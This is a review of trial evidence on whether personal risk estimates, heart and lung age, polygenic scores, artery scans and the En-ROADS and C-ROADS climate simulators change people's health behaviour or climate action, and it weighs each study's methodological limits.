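Risk estimates do not seem to frighten many people. Of the 13 trials in Bayne and colleagues' review that measured worry about cancer, ten found no significant change and three found a reduction. However, *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women's Decision-Making Regarding Breast Cancer* (Villain, Downham and colleagues, 2025) pooled two trials of tools that gave women a personal risk and found a small increase in worry, along with better accuracy. One of the two trials had a high risk of bias.

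### Screening decisions

Losing weight or drinking less means making the same choice repeatedly, but screening may take only one appointment, and a clinic can book it and send a reminder. A risk estimate that people believe for a week could in principle be enough to get them screened, even if they have forgotten it three months later.

Villain and colleagues reviewed 22 interactive tools for women deciding whether to have a mammogram. The tools had no clear effect on screening within six months. At 12 to 16 months, women who had used one were 14% more likely to have been screened. If 50 in 100 women would have been screened without a tool, 57 would be screened with one.

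The 12-to-16-month analysis does not show that personal risk estimates work, because only two of its five tools used the woman's risk of breast cancer. The other three used information such as her beliefs about screening or her reasons for avoiding it. Villain and colleagues report that the two kinds of tool had different effects, but their statistics are hard to reconcile. They found no inconsistency among all five results but extreme inconsistency among three of them. Three of the five trials also had a high risk of bias.

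Higher attendance is not always the aim, and a health service that judged these tools by attendance alone would count a woman's informed decision to wait as a failure. In two trials of tools that did not assess the individual woman, users were almost twice as likely as the comparison group to say they did not want a mammogram. Users of such tools were also more likely to make an informed choice, meaning one that reflected both adequate knowledge and their own attitude to screening. *Women delay breast screening after learning of pros and cons*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a survey of 495 American women aged 39 to 49. Some preferred to wait after receiving a personal risk estimate and information about the benefits and harms of screening.

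The clearest test of whether a personal risk estimate adds anything comes from bowel cancer screening. HealthDay's *Providing personalized risk messages has no overall effect on CRC screening uptake* (2025) reports that Peter Schwartz and colleagues randomly assigned 1,084 American patients who were due for screening to a decision aid with or without a message about their own risk. The researchers also varied whether the notification to each patient's doctor or other provider included the patient's risk.

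Neither message affected how many patients completed colorectal cancer screening within six months, according to ACP Gastroenterology's *CRC screening completion not improved by personalizing risk info* (2025). But in one of the two health systems, patients who saw their risk were more likely to have a stool test, according to Cavallo's *Study Finds Personalized Risk Messages Had No Effect in Raising Colorectal Cancer* (2025). Because this difference appeared in only one system, it could easily be chance.

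Personal estimates may have more influence on which test people choose. For *Colorectal cancer screening based on predicted risk*, Plys, Bulliard and colleagues (2024) posted brochures to 515 Swiss adults who had not yet been invited to screening. Half received the standard brochure, which compares a stool test with colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The others received a brochure showing their own 15-year risk of bowel cancer and the test the researchers recommended at that level of risk. This personalised brochure was not interactive.

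| Reported after six months | Personal risk and recommendation | Standard brochure |
|---|---|---|
| Had any screening test | 50% | 49% |
| Had a test that suited their risk | 37% | 23% |

About 98% of participants were at low risk, and the recommended test for them was a stool test. The brochure therefore mostly led people to choose a stool test instead of a colonoscopy. Subtracting one row from the other suggests that about 13% of the first group had a test they didn't need, compared with 26% of the second. These figures are based on participants' own reports, and the researchers counted a colonoscopy appointment as a completed test. The trial included nobody at high risk, so it could not show whether the brochure would persuade people who need a colonoscopy to have one.

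The recommendation probably mattered more than the risk estimate, because a patient can't tell which test to book from a figure like 1.4%. Plys and colleagues cite an earlier study in which risk information without a recommendation did not affect the choice of test. In another, health professionals gave patients both, and appropriate screening rose by 21%.

Some tools have helped lung cancer screening by finding people who qualify. Eligibility in the United States depends on age and on how much a person has smoked, which medical records often don't show accurately. MyLungHealth, a web application that patients can open before an appointment, explains screening and shows their personal risk. In a randomised trial with 31,303 adults, researchers added it to a system that already prompted doctors. Doctors then identified more eligible patients and ordered more scans. Managed Healthcare Executive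 (2026) attributes the better identification to more accurate smoking histories. The increase in completed scans was limited, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the trial, *Enhancement of Patient-Centered Lung Cancer Screening*.

MyLungHealth could have achieved this without changing anyone's beliefs about their risk. In *MyLungHealth, a Patient-Facing Education Tool for Lung Cancer Screening*, Balbin, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe showing versions of the tool to 51 current and former smokers. Some had difficulty interpreting the risk figures, which motivated some participants but not others, and the designers simplified them. Balbin and colleagues also report that screening rates at one of the health systems had risen from 6.8% to 22.8% after it introduced an earlier calculator and prompts for doctors. Later prompts to patients increased screening only modestly. These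 were comparisons over time, so other changes may have contributed.

A second lung cancer programme, mPATH-Lung, did increase completed scans. Researchers sent it directly to patients, outside any clinic visit. HealthDay's *Direct to patient digital health program improves lung cancer screening rates* reports that 24.5% of the 669 people assigned to it had a chest scan, compared with 17.0% of the 664 who received enhanced usual care. The trial tested the programme only as a whole.

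## Heart, diabetes and lung scores

Like cancer calculators, heart disease calculators often show middle-aged users a small percentage, which gives them little reason to change anything. Designers have tried to make the result more persuasive by restating it as an age, adding genetic information or showing people pictures of their own arteries. Doctors also use heart scores to decide who should take medicine, so a score could prevent heart attacks even if no patient changed a habit.

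### From a percentage to a heart age

Researchers build a heart score by recording the age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits of thousands of people, then following them for years to see who has a heart attack or stroke. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* describes three widely used scores. Framingham is based on a group of Americans recruited several decades ago, ASSIGN on a Scottish study, and QRISK2 on the records of general practices in England and Wales.

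The data give each risk factor a weight. A new user's risk is roughly that of a healthy person of the same age and sex, multiplied by a factor for each unhealthy reading. (Strictly, these factors multiply the rate at which heart attacks and strokes occur, but at low risk the percentage changes in almost the same proportion.)

In this example with invented numbers, Sara is 40, smokes, and has slightly raised blood pressure and cholesterol. A healthy woman of her age has a 2% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Smoking multiplies this by 1.7, and her raised blood pressure and cholesterol multiply it by 1.2 each, so her risk is 2% × 1.7 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 5%. That sounds small, since about 95 in 100 women like her will have neither in that time.

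To find her heart age, the calculator looks for the age at which a woman with healthy readings would have the same 5% risk.

| Age | Ten-year risk with healthy readings | Ten-year risk with average readings |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 45 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 55 | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Sara is 40, but her heart age is 55. Without a smoker's extra risk, her percentage risk would fall by only two points, to about 3%, but her heart age would fall by nine years, to 46.

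Some calculators compare users with average people instead of healthy ones. Such a calculator would give Sara a heart age of about 48, although her risk is the same. The review *Interventions Using Heart Age for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Communication* notes that the same person can get an older heart age from one calculator and a younger one from another.

### Heart age against the percentage

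That review covers five online experiments, with 5,514 participants, that compared heart age with a percentage risk. In one, 570 Australians aged 45 to 64 received either a heart age or a percentage. Two weeks later, 32% of the heart age group could recall their exact result, compared with 16% of the percentage group. Most participants were at low risk, but those in the heart age group were more likely to think their risk was moderate or high. They also found their result less believable. The two groups did not differ in their intentions, or in their reported diet, exercise or smoking two weeks later. The largest experiment, with 3,630 Americans, also found no effect on intentions. In a Dutch experiment, heart age strengthened some intentions, but participants saw hypothetical results.

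Bonner (2022), in *The Impact of Health Literacy–Sensitive Design and Heart Age*, reports a later trial with a longer follow-up, in 859 Australians aged 45 to 74 who had no heart disease and took no medicine to prevent it. Everyone saw their five-year risk as a percentage, and a randomly chosen half also saw their heart age. Straight afterwards, both groups scored 4.6 out of 7 for intention to change their lifestyle. The heart age group found the information slightly less credible (4.9 against 5.1 out of 7). After four weeks, 596 people answered again, and the researchers found no overall difference in habits between the groups. Among those who had seen both numbers, only 11% remembered their exact heart age and 6% their exact percentage.

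One result for heart age was encouraging. Among the roughly half of participants whose heart age was older than their real age, those who saw it went on to report about half a session more vigorous exercise a week, and half a serving more vegetables a day, than those who did not. But the researchers made dozens of comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so a few chance findings are likely. The people who reported more exercise had not expressed a stronger intention to change. Bonner suggests checking the result with pedometers.

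The same trial compared existing materials from the Heart Foundation, an Australian charity, with two decision aids, one of them written in simpler language. All three tools let people see how changes would affect their risk, so the trial did not measure the effect of using a calculator compared with using none. After four weeks, just over half of the people who had used a decision aid knew whether their risk was low, medium or high, compared with 39% of those who had used the existing materials.

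People who used the simpler aid also reported eating about 0.7 more servings of fruit a day than those who used the existing materials. The simpler aid included an "if-then" plan, such as eating a piece of fruit whenever the user would normally have an unhealthy snack with a cup of tea. If the increase was real, the plan is a more likely cause than the risk estimate, which all three groups received. However, people who used the simpler aid did not report eating fewer unhealthy snacks.

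The best results for heart age come from a Spanish workplace trial in the earlier review. Researchers randomly assigned 2,844 employees to receive usual care, their risk as a percentage, or their heart age, and measured them again a year later.

| Change over one year | Usual care | Percentage | Heart age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise sessions a week | −0.35 | +0.68 | +0.88 |
| Share who smoked (percentage points) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
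| Weight (kg) | +0.72 | −0.22 | −0.77 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | +1.0 | −2.3 | −4.4 |

Weight and blood pressure are harder to misreport than exercise, so this is better evidence of a benefit than most trials provide. It is weaker evidence that heart age works better than a percentage. The heart age group used an interactive website, while staff told the other group their percentage in person, so the website could account for the difference. The researchers also did not report a direct statistical comparison between those two groups. In Norway, 257 pharmacy customers received standard advice about their risk, and some were also told their heart age. Four weeks later, being told their heart age had made no difference to their exercise, cholesterol or blood pressure.

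### Activity measured with a device

Most of these trials relied on people's own reports of how much they exercised, but INFORM, a British trial of online heart risk information, used wrist-worn motion sensors. *Effect of communicating phenotypic and genetic risk of coronary heart disease* (Silarova, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial randomly assigned 956 blood donors, average age 57, to four groups. One group received nothing and one received online lifestyle advice. The other two received the advice and an estimate of their ten-year risk of coronary heart disease, which included genetic information for one of the groups. *Factors Associated With Engagement With a Web-Based Lifestyle Intervention* reports that people given an estimate saw a percentage, a heart age and a comparison with someone of the same age and sex who had a healthy lifestyle.

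After 12 weeks, the sensors showed no effect on physical activity. People given a risk estimate moved slightly less than those given nothing, but the difference was well within the margin of error. About 97% of participants completed the trial, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the result.

In *Impact of communicating genetic and phenotypic risk of coronary heart disease*, a conference summary of the trial, Silarova, Sharp and colleagues add that the groups did not differ in perceived risk. People who received only advice reported eating 0.61 more servings of fruit and vegetables a day than those who received nothing, and people who also received a risk estimate reported eating 0.47 more. The advice may have improved diets a little, but there is no sign that the estimate added anything.

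Interviews gave a more favourable impression. The heart age review describes interviews and focus groups with 54 people who had been in groups like INFORM's, most of whom had received a risk estimate. More than two-thirds said they had kept up a lifestyle change, usually a modest one. Only a minority were concerned about their risk. Many thought that a "high" risk meant one above 50%. The women had expected an average risk of 29.5%, but their calculated average was 3.5%, so an accurate percentage was good news for them, as it was for most people in Masson and colleagues' cancer trial.

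*Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* reports a similar trial, in which 569 healthy middle-aged adults in eastern England were randomly assigned to lifestyle advice alone or with an estimate of their diabetes risk, which for some was based on their genes. After eight weeks, the estimates had no detectable effect on measured physical activity. The postal study of diabetes risk accuracy described earlier appears to have used the 379 people who were given estimates in this trial, since it had the same number of participants. If so, many of these people had a more accurate view of their risk after eight weeks without becoming more active.

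### Adding a polygenic score

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many gene variants. A user might take it more seriously than a percentage based on weight and cholesterol because it seems more personal. But someone with a high genetic risk could decide that changing their habits is pointless, and someone with a low risk could decide that it is unnecessary.

In *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score*, Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 3,177 adults in Finland to receive their ten-year risks of type 2 diabetes and coronary heart disease, calculated with or without polygenic scores. The scores used nearly 7 million genetic variants for diabetes and 6.6 million for heart disease. Participants also received a health report and could use an interactive calculator to see how changing their habits would alter their risk.

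The table shows what they reported about 80 days later. A MET minute is the energy a person uses in one minute of sitting quietly, and an hour of moderate exercise counts as about 270 MET minutes.

| | With polygenic scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity (MET minutes a week) | 1,666 | 1,620 |
| Alcoholic drinks a week | 1.46 | 1.34 |
| Fruit and vegetables (scale from 1 to 5) | 3.51 | 3.51 |
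| Sought a medical examination or treatment | 9.0% | 8.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The margins of error for exercise, alcohol and diet exclude effects larger than about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, so the scores probably didn't motivate or discourage people much. The margin for seeking medical help is much wider, and the scores could have done anything from halving the odds to doubling them.

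The trial's main weakness is that 62% of participants did not return the survey about their habits and 87% did not return the one about medical help. The researchers also lacked usable measurements from before the trial, so they could compare the groups only at the end. Because everyone received an ordinary risk estimate, the trial shows only that adding genetic information made little difference.

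### Lung age and smoking

Lung age has produced better results than heart age. A smoker blows into a spirometer, which measures how much air they can force out in one second. Their lung age is the age of an average healthy person with the same result.

In the Step2quit trial, Parkes and colleagues tested 561 smokers over the age of 35 at five general practices in Hertfordshire, England. Everyone took the breathing test, was advised to quit and could be referred to a stop-smoking service. Half were told their lung age, and the others were given only the raw measurement. A year later, saliva tests confirmed that 13.6% of the lung age group had quit, compared with 6.4% of the others, or one extra person quitting for every 14 told their lung age. Since both groups had the same test and advice, the difference was probably due to how the result was presented.

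It is less clear why lung age worked. Smokers with the worst results were no more likely to quit than those with normal results, which is not what we would expect if lung age works by frightening people. *How old are you, really?*, a paper on expressing health risks as ages, notes that the trial led to recommendations to use lung age routinely. It also cites a study of 144 smokers that cast doubt on whether lung age increases motivation, and a suggestion that a normal result could reduce it.

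Two later trials produced different results. *Effectiveness of the spirometry-based motivational intervention to quit smoking* (Martín-Luján, Santigosa-Ayala and colleagues, 2023) studied 614 smokers in Spain. *Randomised controlled trial testing effectiveness of feedback about lung age or exhaled CO* (Gjorgjievski, Stavrikj and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,367 smokers in North Macedonia, about a third of whom were assigned to learn their lung age.

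| Trial | Comparison group | Time of check | Confirmed as having quit, lung age group | Confirmed as having quit, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Same breathing test, raw result | 12 months | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| Spain | Shorter advice, no breathing test | 12 months | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| North Macedonia | Brief advice, no breathing test | 4 weeks | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| North Macedonia | Brief advice, no breathing test | 26 weeks | 1.6% | 0.2% |

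The Spanish trial cannot show how much lung age contributed, because smokers in the lung age group spent 15 minutes with a health professional, compared with five for the others. More of them were also preparing to quit when the trial began (19% against 11%), though the benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

As in England, smokers did not need a bad result to quit. Among the Spanish smokers who took the test, 8.3% of those with normal results quit, compared with 9.8% of those with impaired lungs. Staff told people with normal results that it was a good time to stop because their lungs had not yet deteriorated. This could have strengthened their belief that quitting would still help (response efficacy), but the trial did not test whether the explanation led more of them to quit.

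The North Macedonian trial found no clear benefit. At 26 weeks, seven people in the lung age group had quit smoking, compared with one in the group that received only advice, which is too few to be strong evidence of an effect. Only about 6% of participants were motivated to quit at the start, and their doctors could not prescribe medicine to help them. Four weeks after the test, 37% of the lung age group said they had cut down, compared with 28% of the advice group, but the difference had almost disappeared by 26 weeks.

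An earlier review, *Spirometry to increase smoking cessation rate*, found that giving smokers their breathing test results increased quitting in only two of seven trials. Both presented the results as lung age.

In all these trials a health professional gave the result in person, so the findings may not apply to an online calculator. But personal contact does not always help. In the Hungarian study of heart risk described earlier, Ehrenberger and colleagues offered some participants a session of about 50 minutes with a psychologist, who explained the risk and helped them plan changes. A year later, 44% of this group placed themselves in the right risk category, compared with 50% of those who received only a written report. The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups' health outcomes did not differ either.

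### Pictures of a patient's own arteries

French and colleagues reviewed how different kinds of personal risk information affect behaviour. Images, which can show existing damage such as a narrowing artery, had the most promising effects, but even they had more null results than positive ones. Numerical estimates, which describe something that may never happen, were especially unpromising.

The largest trial of artery pictures in the heart age review is VIPVIZA, which randomised 3,532 people in northern Sweden. Everyone had an ultrasound scan of the carotid arteries in the neck. *Associations between lifestyle and initiation of cardiovascular preventive medicines in 60-year-olds* reports that the intervention group received a simplified picture of their arteries, a graphic showing whether fatty deposits were present, and an estimate of the arteries' age. Their doctors received the same information,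 and a nurse phoned each participant to discuss it.

After a year, the group that saw the pictures had a larger fall in cholesterol and a lower calculated heart risk than the comparison group, and more of them were taking cholesterol-lowering medicine. Weight and blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. The benefit probably came at least partly from medicine, though the trial cannot separate the effect of patients seeing the pictures from the effect of doctors receiving them.

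Another kind of scan measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of disease. Scheu, Alwan and colleagues (2025), in *Coronary atherosclerosis screening in asymptomatic adults*, reviewed seven randomised trials and one observational study of people without symptoms. In the five trials that measured behaviour, including diet, smoking and exercise, most outcomes did not differ between people who learned their calcium score and those who did not.

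There were two exceptions. In one trial of people at increased risk, 94% of those with a calcium score saw their doctor, compared with 63% of the comparison group. In another, 96% of those who knew their score said after three years that they exercised daily, compared with 59% of the others. The second result relies on self-reports and, judging by the numbers given, covers only about half of the trial's 449 participants.

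### What doctors prescribe

Heart scores are meant to show who would benefit enough from medicine to justify taking it, not to change habits. For example, English guidance in 2007 recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for adults with a ten-year risk of 20% or more. But a doctor should advise every smoker to stop, whatever their score, as the heart age review points out.

According to Australian figures cited by Bonner, up to 75% of high-risk patients do not receive the recommended medicine, while 25% of low-risk patients take medicine that is very unlikely to help them. A good score should therefore increase prescriptions for some people and reduce them for others.

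Calcium scans led doctors to recommend preventive medicine to fewer people in one trial, and led more people to start it in another. In the first, the largest of the calcium trials, with 43,447 participants, doctors used either the scan or ordinary risk factors to decide whom to treat. They recommended medicine to 31% of men when they used the scan and 43% when they used ordinary risk factors. For women, the figures were 17% and 27%. In the second trial, of 600 people at increased risk, 46% of the scan group started medicine, compared with 20% of the comparison group.

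The researchers in these trials gave doctors rules for using the results. In another trial, with 2,137 people, the researchers only advised patients to share their scan with their doctor. Over four years, 24% of the people scanned started blood pressure medicine, compared with 18% of the others. Scheu and colleagues say the scan also improved blood pressure, but their figures show a fall of 5 mm Hg with the scan and 7 without it, so this claim is unreliable.

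A risk estimate may add little when patients in both groups of a trial already receive medical treatment. The heart age review describes a Canadian trial in which doctors gave about 1,500 patients a printed risk profile, including a heart age, and updated it over a year. These patients' LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by 51.2 mg/dL, compared with 48.0 mg/dL in a similar number of patients who received usual care. The drop without the profile was therefore about 94% as large.

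A score can also influence what doctors and patients discuss. *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Personalized Multi-Condition Risk Assessment in Primary Care* (Haas, Baer and colleagues, 2017) studied 3,703 American patients with upcoming appointments. Before their appointments, some completed a risk assessment covering heart disease, diabetes and two cancers, and their answers went into their medical records. In this group, 78.5% said they had discussed ways to improve their health, compared with 74.1% of the others. Their beliefs about diabetes risk became slightly more accurate, but the improvement for heart disease was too small to distinguish from chance.

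How doctors use the calculator may matter too. The heart age review describes a British study of 173 recorded consultations in which doctors used either QRISK2 or JBS3, a calculator that also shows heart age. Doctors showed patients how changes would affect their risk in 92% of consultations with JBS3, compared with 22% with QRISK2. With JBS3, 32% of patients asked questions about their risk, compared with 12% with QRISK2. The review does not treat this as a randomised comparison, so the doctors or their patients may have differed in other ways. Even with JBS3, doctors spent only about a tenth of the consultation discussing risk. A related study found that they consistently failed to check whether patients had understood.

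Better prescribing should eventually reduce heart attacks, but these trials have been too small or too short to show it. The three calcium studies that reported deaths, heart attacks and similar events recorded only 52 such events among 6,552 people. VIPVIZA may eventually provide better evidence, as its ten-year follow-up is still under way, according to *AI-Assisted Carotid Ultrasound for Nonexpert Use in Primary Care Cardiovascular Prevention*.

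## The En-ROADS and C-ROADS climate simulators

Climate Interactive, an American non-profit, developed the C-ROADS and En-ROADS simulators with the MIT Sloan School of Management. Both are interactive but not personalised, because they estimate how much the whole planet will warm and users adjust simulated treaties, taxes and technologies instead of their own habits. UMass Lowell (2026) reports that nearly 500,000 people have used them.

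Most research on the effects of En-ROADS and C-ROADS comes from workshops in which people negotiate in groups while a facilitator runs the simulator. People leave these workshops better informed and, by their own account, more willing to act. It is much less clear how much of this is due to the simulator.

### What the simulators compute

In C-ROADS, the user chooses when emissions from each country or group of countries stop growing, when they start to fall and how fast, and how much to limit deforestation and plant trees. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, explain that the model tracks carbon as it moves between the air, plants, soil and four layers of the ocean, then calculates temperature, sea level and ocean acidity up to 2100. The user sees the new curves in about a second, and can also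 change scientific assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The model closely reproduces historical data since 1850 and the projections of larger climate models, though nobody can yet check its figures for 2100.

Many users are surprised that carbon dioxide in the air can keep rising after emissions fall. It builds up like water in a bathtub, where the level rises as long as the tap adds water faster than the drain removes it. Suppose that 100 units enter the air each year and that the oceans and plants remove 50, which is roughly the real ratio. If countries hold emissions at 100, the amount in the air grows by 50 a year, and if they cut emissions to 80, it still grows by 30. It stops growing only when emissions fall to the level of removals.

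En-ROADS starts a step earlier, with the policies and economic conditions that produce emissions. The user can tax coal, subsidise renewable energy, set a carbon price, make buildings more efficient or change the growth of the population and the economy. There are almost 30 main settings. Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues (2019), in *The Climate Action Simulation*, explain that the model builds on a formula called the Kaya identity:

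CO₂ from fossil fuels = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

In a hypothetical example, the population grows by 25%, GDP per person doubles, and the energy needed per unit of GDP halves. Emissions are then 1.25 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as high as before, despite the large gain in efficiency. To halve emissions from their original level, the world would also have to cut CO₂ per unit of energy by 60%, since 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5.

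The model also includes delays. It assumes that a coal plant takes six years to build and runs for 30 years, unless a policy closes it early or makes it more expensive to run. Cheaper clean energy also leads people to use more energy, which cancels part of the benefit. For these reasons, a single policy often moves the temperature curve less than users expect.

### How a workshop runs

In World Climate, the workshop built around C-ROADS, participants play delegates at a UN climate summit, representing the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries or other developing countries. Each delegation receives a two-page memo about its interests. The facilitator plays a senior UN official and opens with a talk on the causes and dangers of climate change. After negotiating, each delegation announces its plans for emissions and forests, and how much money it will give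 to or request from a climate fund. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, and everyone sees the resulting temperature.

In the researchers' experience, the first round of pledges always misses the target of keeping warming below 2 °C and often leads to about 3.3 °C. The facilitator uses the bathtub comparison to explain why, shows maps of flooded coastal cities and sends the delegations back to negotiate. After two or three rounds, the session ends with a group discussion. The whole session lasts up to three hours, and Climate Interactive recommends groups of 8 to 50 people.

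The Climate Action Simulation is a similar workshop built around En-ROADS, but its delegations represent industries and campaigners as well as governments. The fossil fuel delegation gets sweets to symbolise its wealth and to bargain with. The campaigners get paper and markers for protest signs. If time is short and the group hasn't reached the temperature goal, the facilitator keeps asking for new pledges until it does. In the closing discussion, the facilitator tests policies one at a time, which leads participants to conclude that no single policy is enough. The facilitator also asks what they could change in their own lives, such as their diet or how they travel.

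Rooney-Varga and her co-authors designed the workshops this way because they think information alone rarely leads people to act on climate change. People can follow only two or three interacting variables at a time, they respond to risks emotionally, and they take cues from those around them. Nobody can experiment on the real climate, so the simulator lets people test policies and see the results. The role-play is meant to add the emotional and social side. Pilots and doctors train with similar combinations of simulators and role-play.

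### Surveys before and after a workshop

The 2018 study covered 39 World Climate sessions in eight countries, with 2,042 participants ranging from schoolchildren to executives. Participants filled in surveys shortly before and after their session, and 42% of them gave usable answers. In the table, percentages are the share of people who answered correctly, and the other scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Before | After | Change in SD |
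|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that humans are the main cause of climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understood how carbon dioxide accumulates | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of the effects of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The study had no comparison group, but the surveys were usually too close together for outside events to explain much of the change. Self-selection probably isn't the main explanation either, because the 44% of participants who had to attend for a course unrelated to climate change had similar gains to those who chose to come.

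A more serious concern is that participants may have answered to please the researchers, especially on the question about intentions, because they had just spent hours with a facilitator who talked about the dangers of climate change. The right answer to the carbon dioxide question is harder to guess, so the improvement on it is better evidence of learning, although half the participants got it wrong afterwards.

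The gains came mainly from people who started with low scores. In the third of participants who initially felt the least urgency, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while in the top third it fell from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain that people near the top of the scale had no room to rise. Regression to the mean would also produce this pattern, including the small fall at the top, but it would not raise the average for the whole group.

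The researchers also examined whether the workshop influenced people whose politics might make them sceptical. Among American participants who opposed government regulation of markets, the share who knew that humans are the main cause of climate change rose from 65% to 82%. Among those who favoured regulation, it rose from 86% to 91%. The researchers report that the two groups no longer differed significantly after the workshop. However, they had set a very strict threshold for significance to limit false positives across 104 tests, which also made it easier to conclude that the gap had closed. The remaining nine-point gap would have been significant by the usual standard (p = 0.018).

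People whose sense of urgency or hope increased tended to report stronger intentions to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to intentions. The researchers conclude that emotions matter more than information in motivating people to act. But these were correlations between answers on the same survey, and people who leave a session enthusiastic may give higher answers about both their feelings and their plans.

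The 2019 paper reports a smaller study of the Climate Action Simulation, which also had no comparison group. It covered five sessions with 344 students, 173 of whom completed both surveys.

| | Before | After | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change (maximum 4) | 3.06 | 3.27 | 0.28 |
| Personal importance (maximum 5) | 3.47 | 3.79 | 0.33 |
| Feeling empowered (maximum 5) | 2.91 | 3.22 | 0.36 |
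| Likelihood of political action (maximum 4) | 2.32 | 2.55 | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of cutting their own emissions (maximum 4) | 3.18 | 3.23 | 0.07 |

The last change was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the workshop, which puts more emphasis on policies that affect everyone than on individual effort.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues also report that students better understood what it takes to stabilise carbon dioxide, but the evidence is weak. It comes from two questions put to about 30 business students. Answers to one question hardly changed. The other was whether carbon dioxide would stabilise if people burned fossil fuels at a dramatically lower rate, and the share who said yes appears to have fallen from 73% to 50%. The researchers count this as an improvement, but a large enough cut would stabilise carbon dioxide, so "yes" is a defensible answer.

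### What participants did later

The first two studies measured only what people intended to do. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) followed participants for longer and analysed data from 1,246 people who took part in the Climate Action Simulation. According to the abstract of their paper, *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, gains in knowledge and engagement lasted six months and the simulation led to "real-world actions". The abstract mentions no comparison group.

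Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) describes these as actions that participants attributed to the simulation. Participants therefore had to judge what they would have done without the workshop, which is difficult. Someone who campaigns for a climate law a few months later may have planned to anyway. Another reason to be cautious about such judgements is that in the 2018 study, 81% of those who answered said the workshop had increased their motivation, but the average score for intention rose by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

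Changes in behaviour may also not last. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* describes an educational programme for young adults that did not use a simulator. The programme increased collective action, such as activism, but this effect had disappeared by three months.

The most recent study, *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026), looked at people with more power to act. Its 949 participants, in 37 sessions, included elected officials, diplomats and executives. Some did the role-play and others attended a workshop without assigned roles. The researchers could match surveys from before and after the session for about 290 people (31%), and they interviewed 42 participants.

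After the session, participants felt that climate change mattered more to them personally and that they were better able to do something about it. They were also better at telling which policies have a large effect and which, like tree planting, have a small one. Like risk accuracy in the medical trials, this second result measures whether participants agree with the tool.

Most interviewees said they had taken or planned some action. Some mentioned reducing their own emissions, while others described changes at work, such as charging departments for their emissions or moving investments. Because this count combines actions taken with actions planned, it doesn't show how many people had done anything. The interviews also covered only about 4% of participants, and those who agreed to talk may have been the most enthusiastic.

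Public records would be a better test than surveys and interviews. An earlier research plan, *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?*, included comparing what leaders said and did in public before and after using En-ROADS. MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* (2026) lists a master's thesis by Lucia Cheney, a co-author of the 2026 study, on politicians' public statements. The 2026 study's abstract reports only surveys and interviews.

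### Who conducted the research

The people who build and promote the simulators also wrote all four workshop studies. Andrew Jones, the executive director of Climate Interactive, and John Sterman of MIT Sloan, who helped develop C-ROADS and En-ROADS, co-authored each one. The authors also led many of the sessions in the 2018 study.

The simulators are free, so there is no sales motive, and the 2019 paper declares no conflicts of interest. But the organisations use the results to argue for expanding their work. Paris Peace Forum's *MIT Climate Pathways* (2025) cites this research in support of a project that brings the simulators to leaders, and describes the project's efforts to get more funding. After the 2026 study, Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026) announced plans to reach more leaders with the workshops.

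The results may still be right. The data from the 2018 study were published, and the paper checks whether low response rates distorted the results and acknowledges that the study measured only intentions. It suggests comparing World Climate with traditional teaching, although it argues that earlier research had already shown that lectures have little effect. Without such a comparison, we don't know whether a good three-hour lesson would have produced the same gains.

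### En-ROADS without the role-play

Researchers at the University of Hagen, a German distance-learning university, tested En-ROADS alone in a randomised trial published in 2024. They analysed the answers of 249 students, who took part online and had an average age of 32. The students had eight minutes to work out how to limit warming to 1.5 °C. One group explored En-ROADS freely, another also received information about the settings, and a third followed step-by-step instructions. The comparison group instead studied two screenshots of the simulator, one with the default values and one with a combination of settings that met the goal.

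Students who had used En-ROADS gave lower effectiveness ratings than the other group to fossil fuel taxes, renewable energy subsidies, and efficiency in transport, buildings and industry. They gave higher ratings to carbon pricing, a breakthrough in zero-carbon energy, and changes in economic and population growth. Ratings of deforestation and tree planting did not differ significantly.

These results are less certain than they appear, because the researchers tested nine ratings without correcting for the number of tests. None of the differences would have remained significant after the simplest correction. But seven of the nine were significant by the usual standard, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, so some of the differences are probably real.

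Even if the differences are real, they don't show that the students' beliefs became more accurate. Those who had used En-ROADS were more likely to choose carbon dioxide removal as the most influential measure. The researchers consider this a mistake, because current technology can remove only small amounts and uses a lot of energy. They suggest that students who saw one policy after another make little difference may have concluded that some other measure must matter more.

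Leaders in the 2026 workshops shifted their views in a different direction on several of the same topics. The table combines that study's abstract with UMass Lowell's account.

| | Students using En-ROADS alone, compared with the screenshot group | Leaders after a workshop, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
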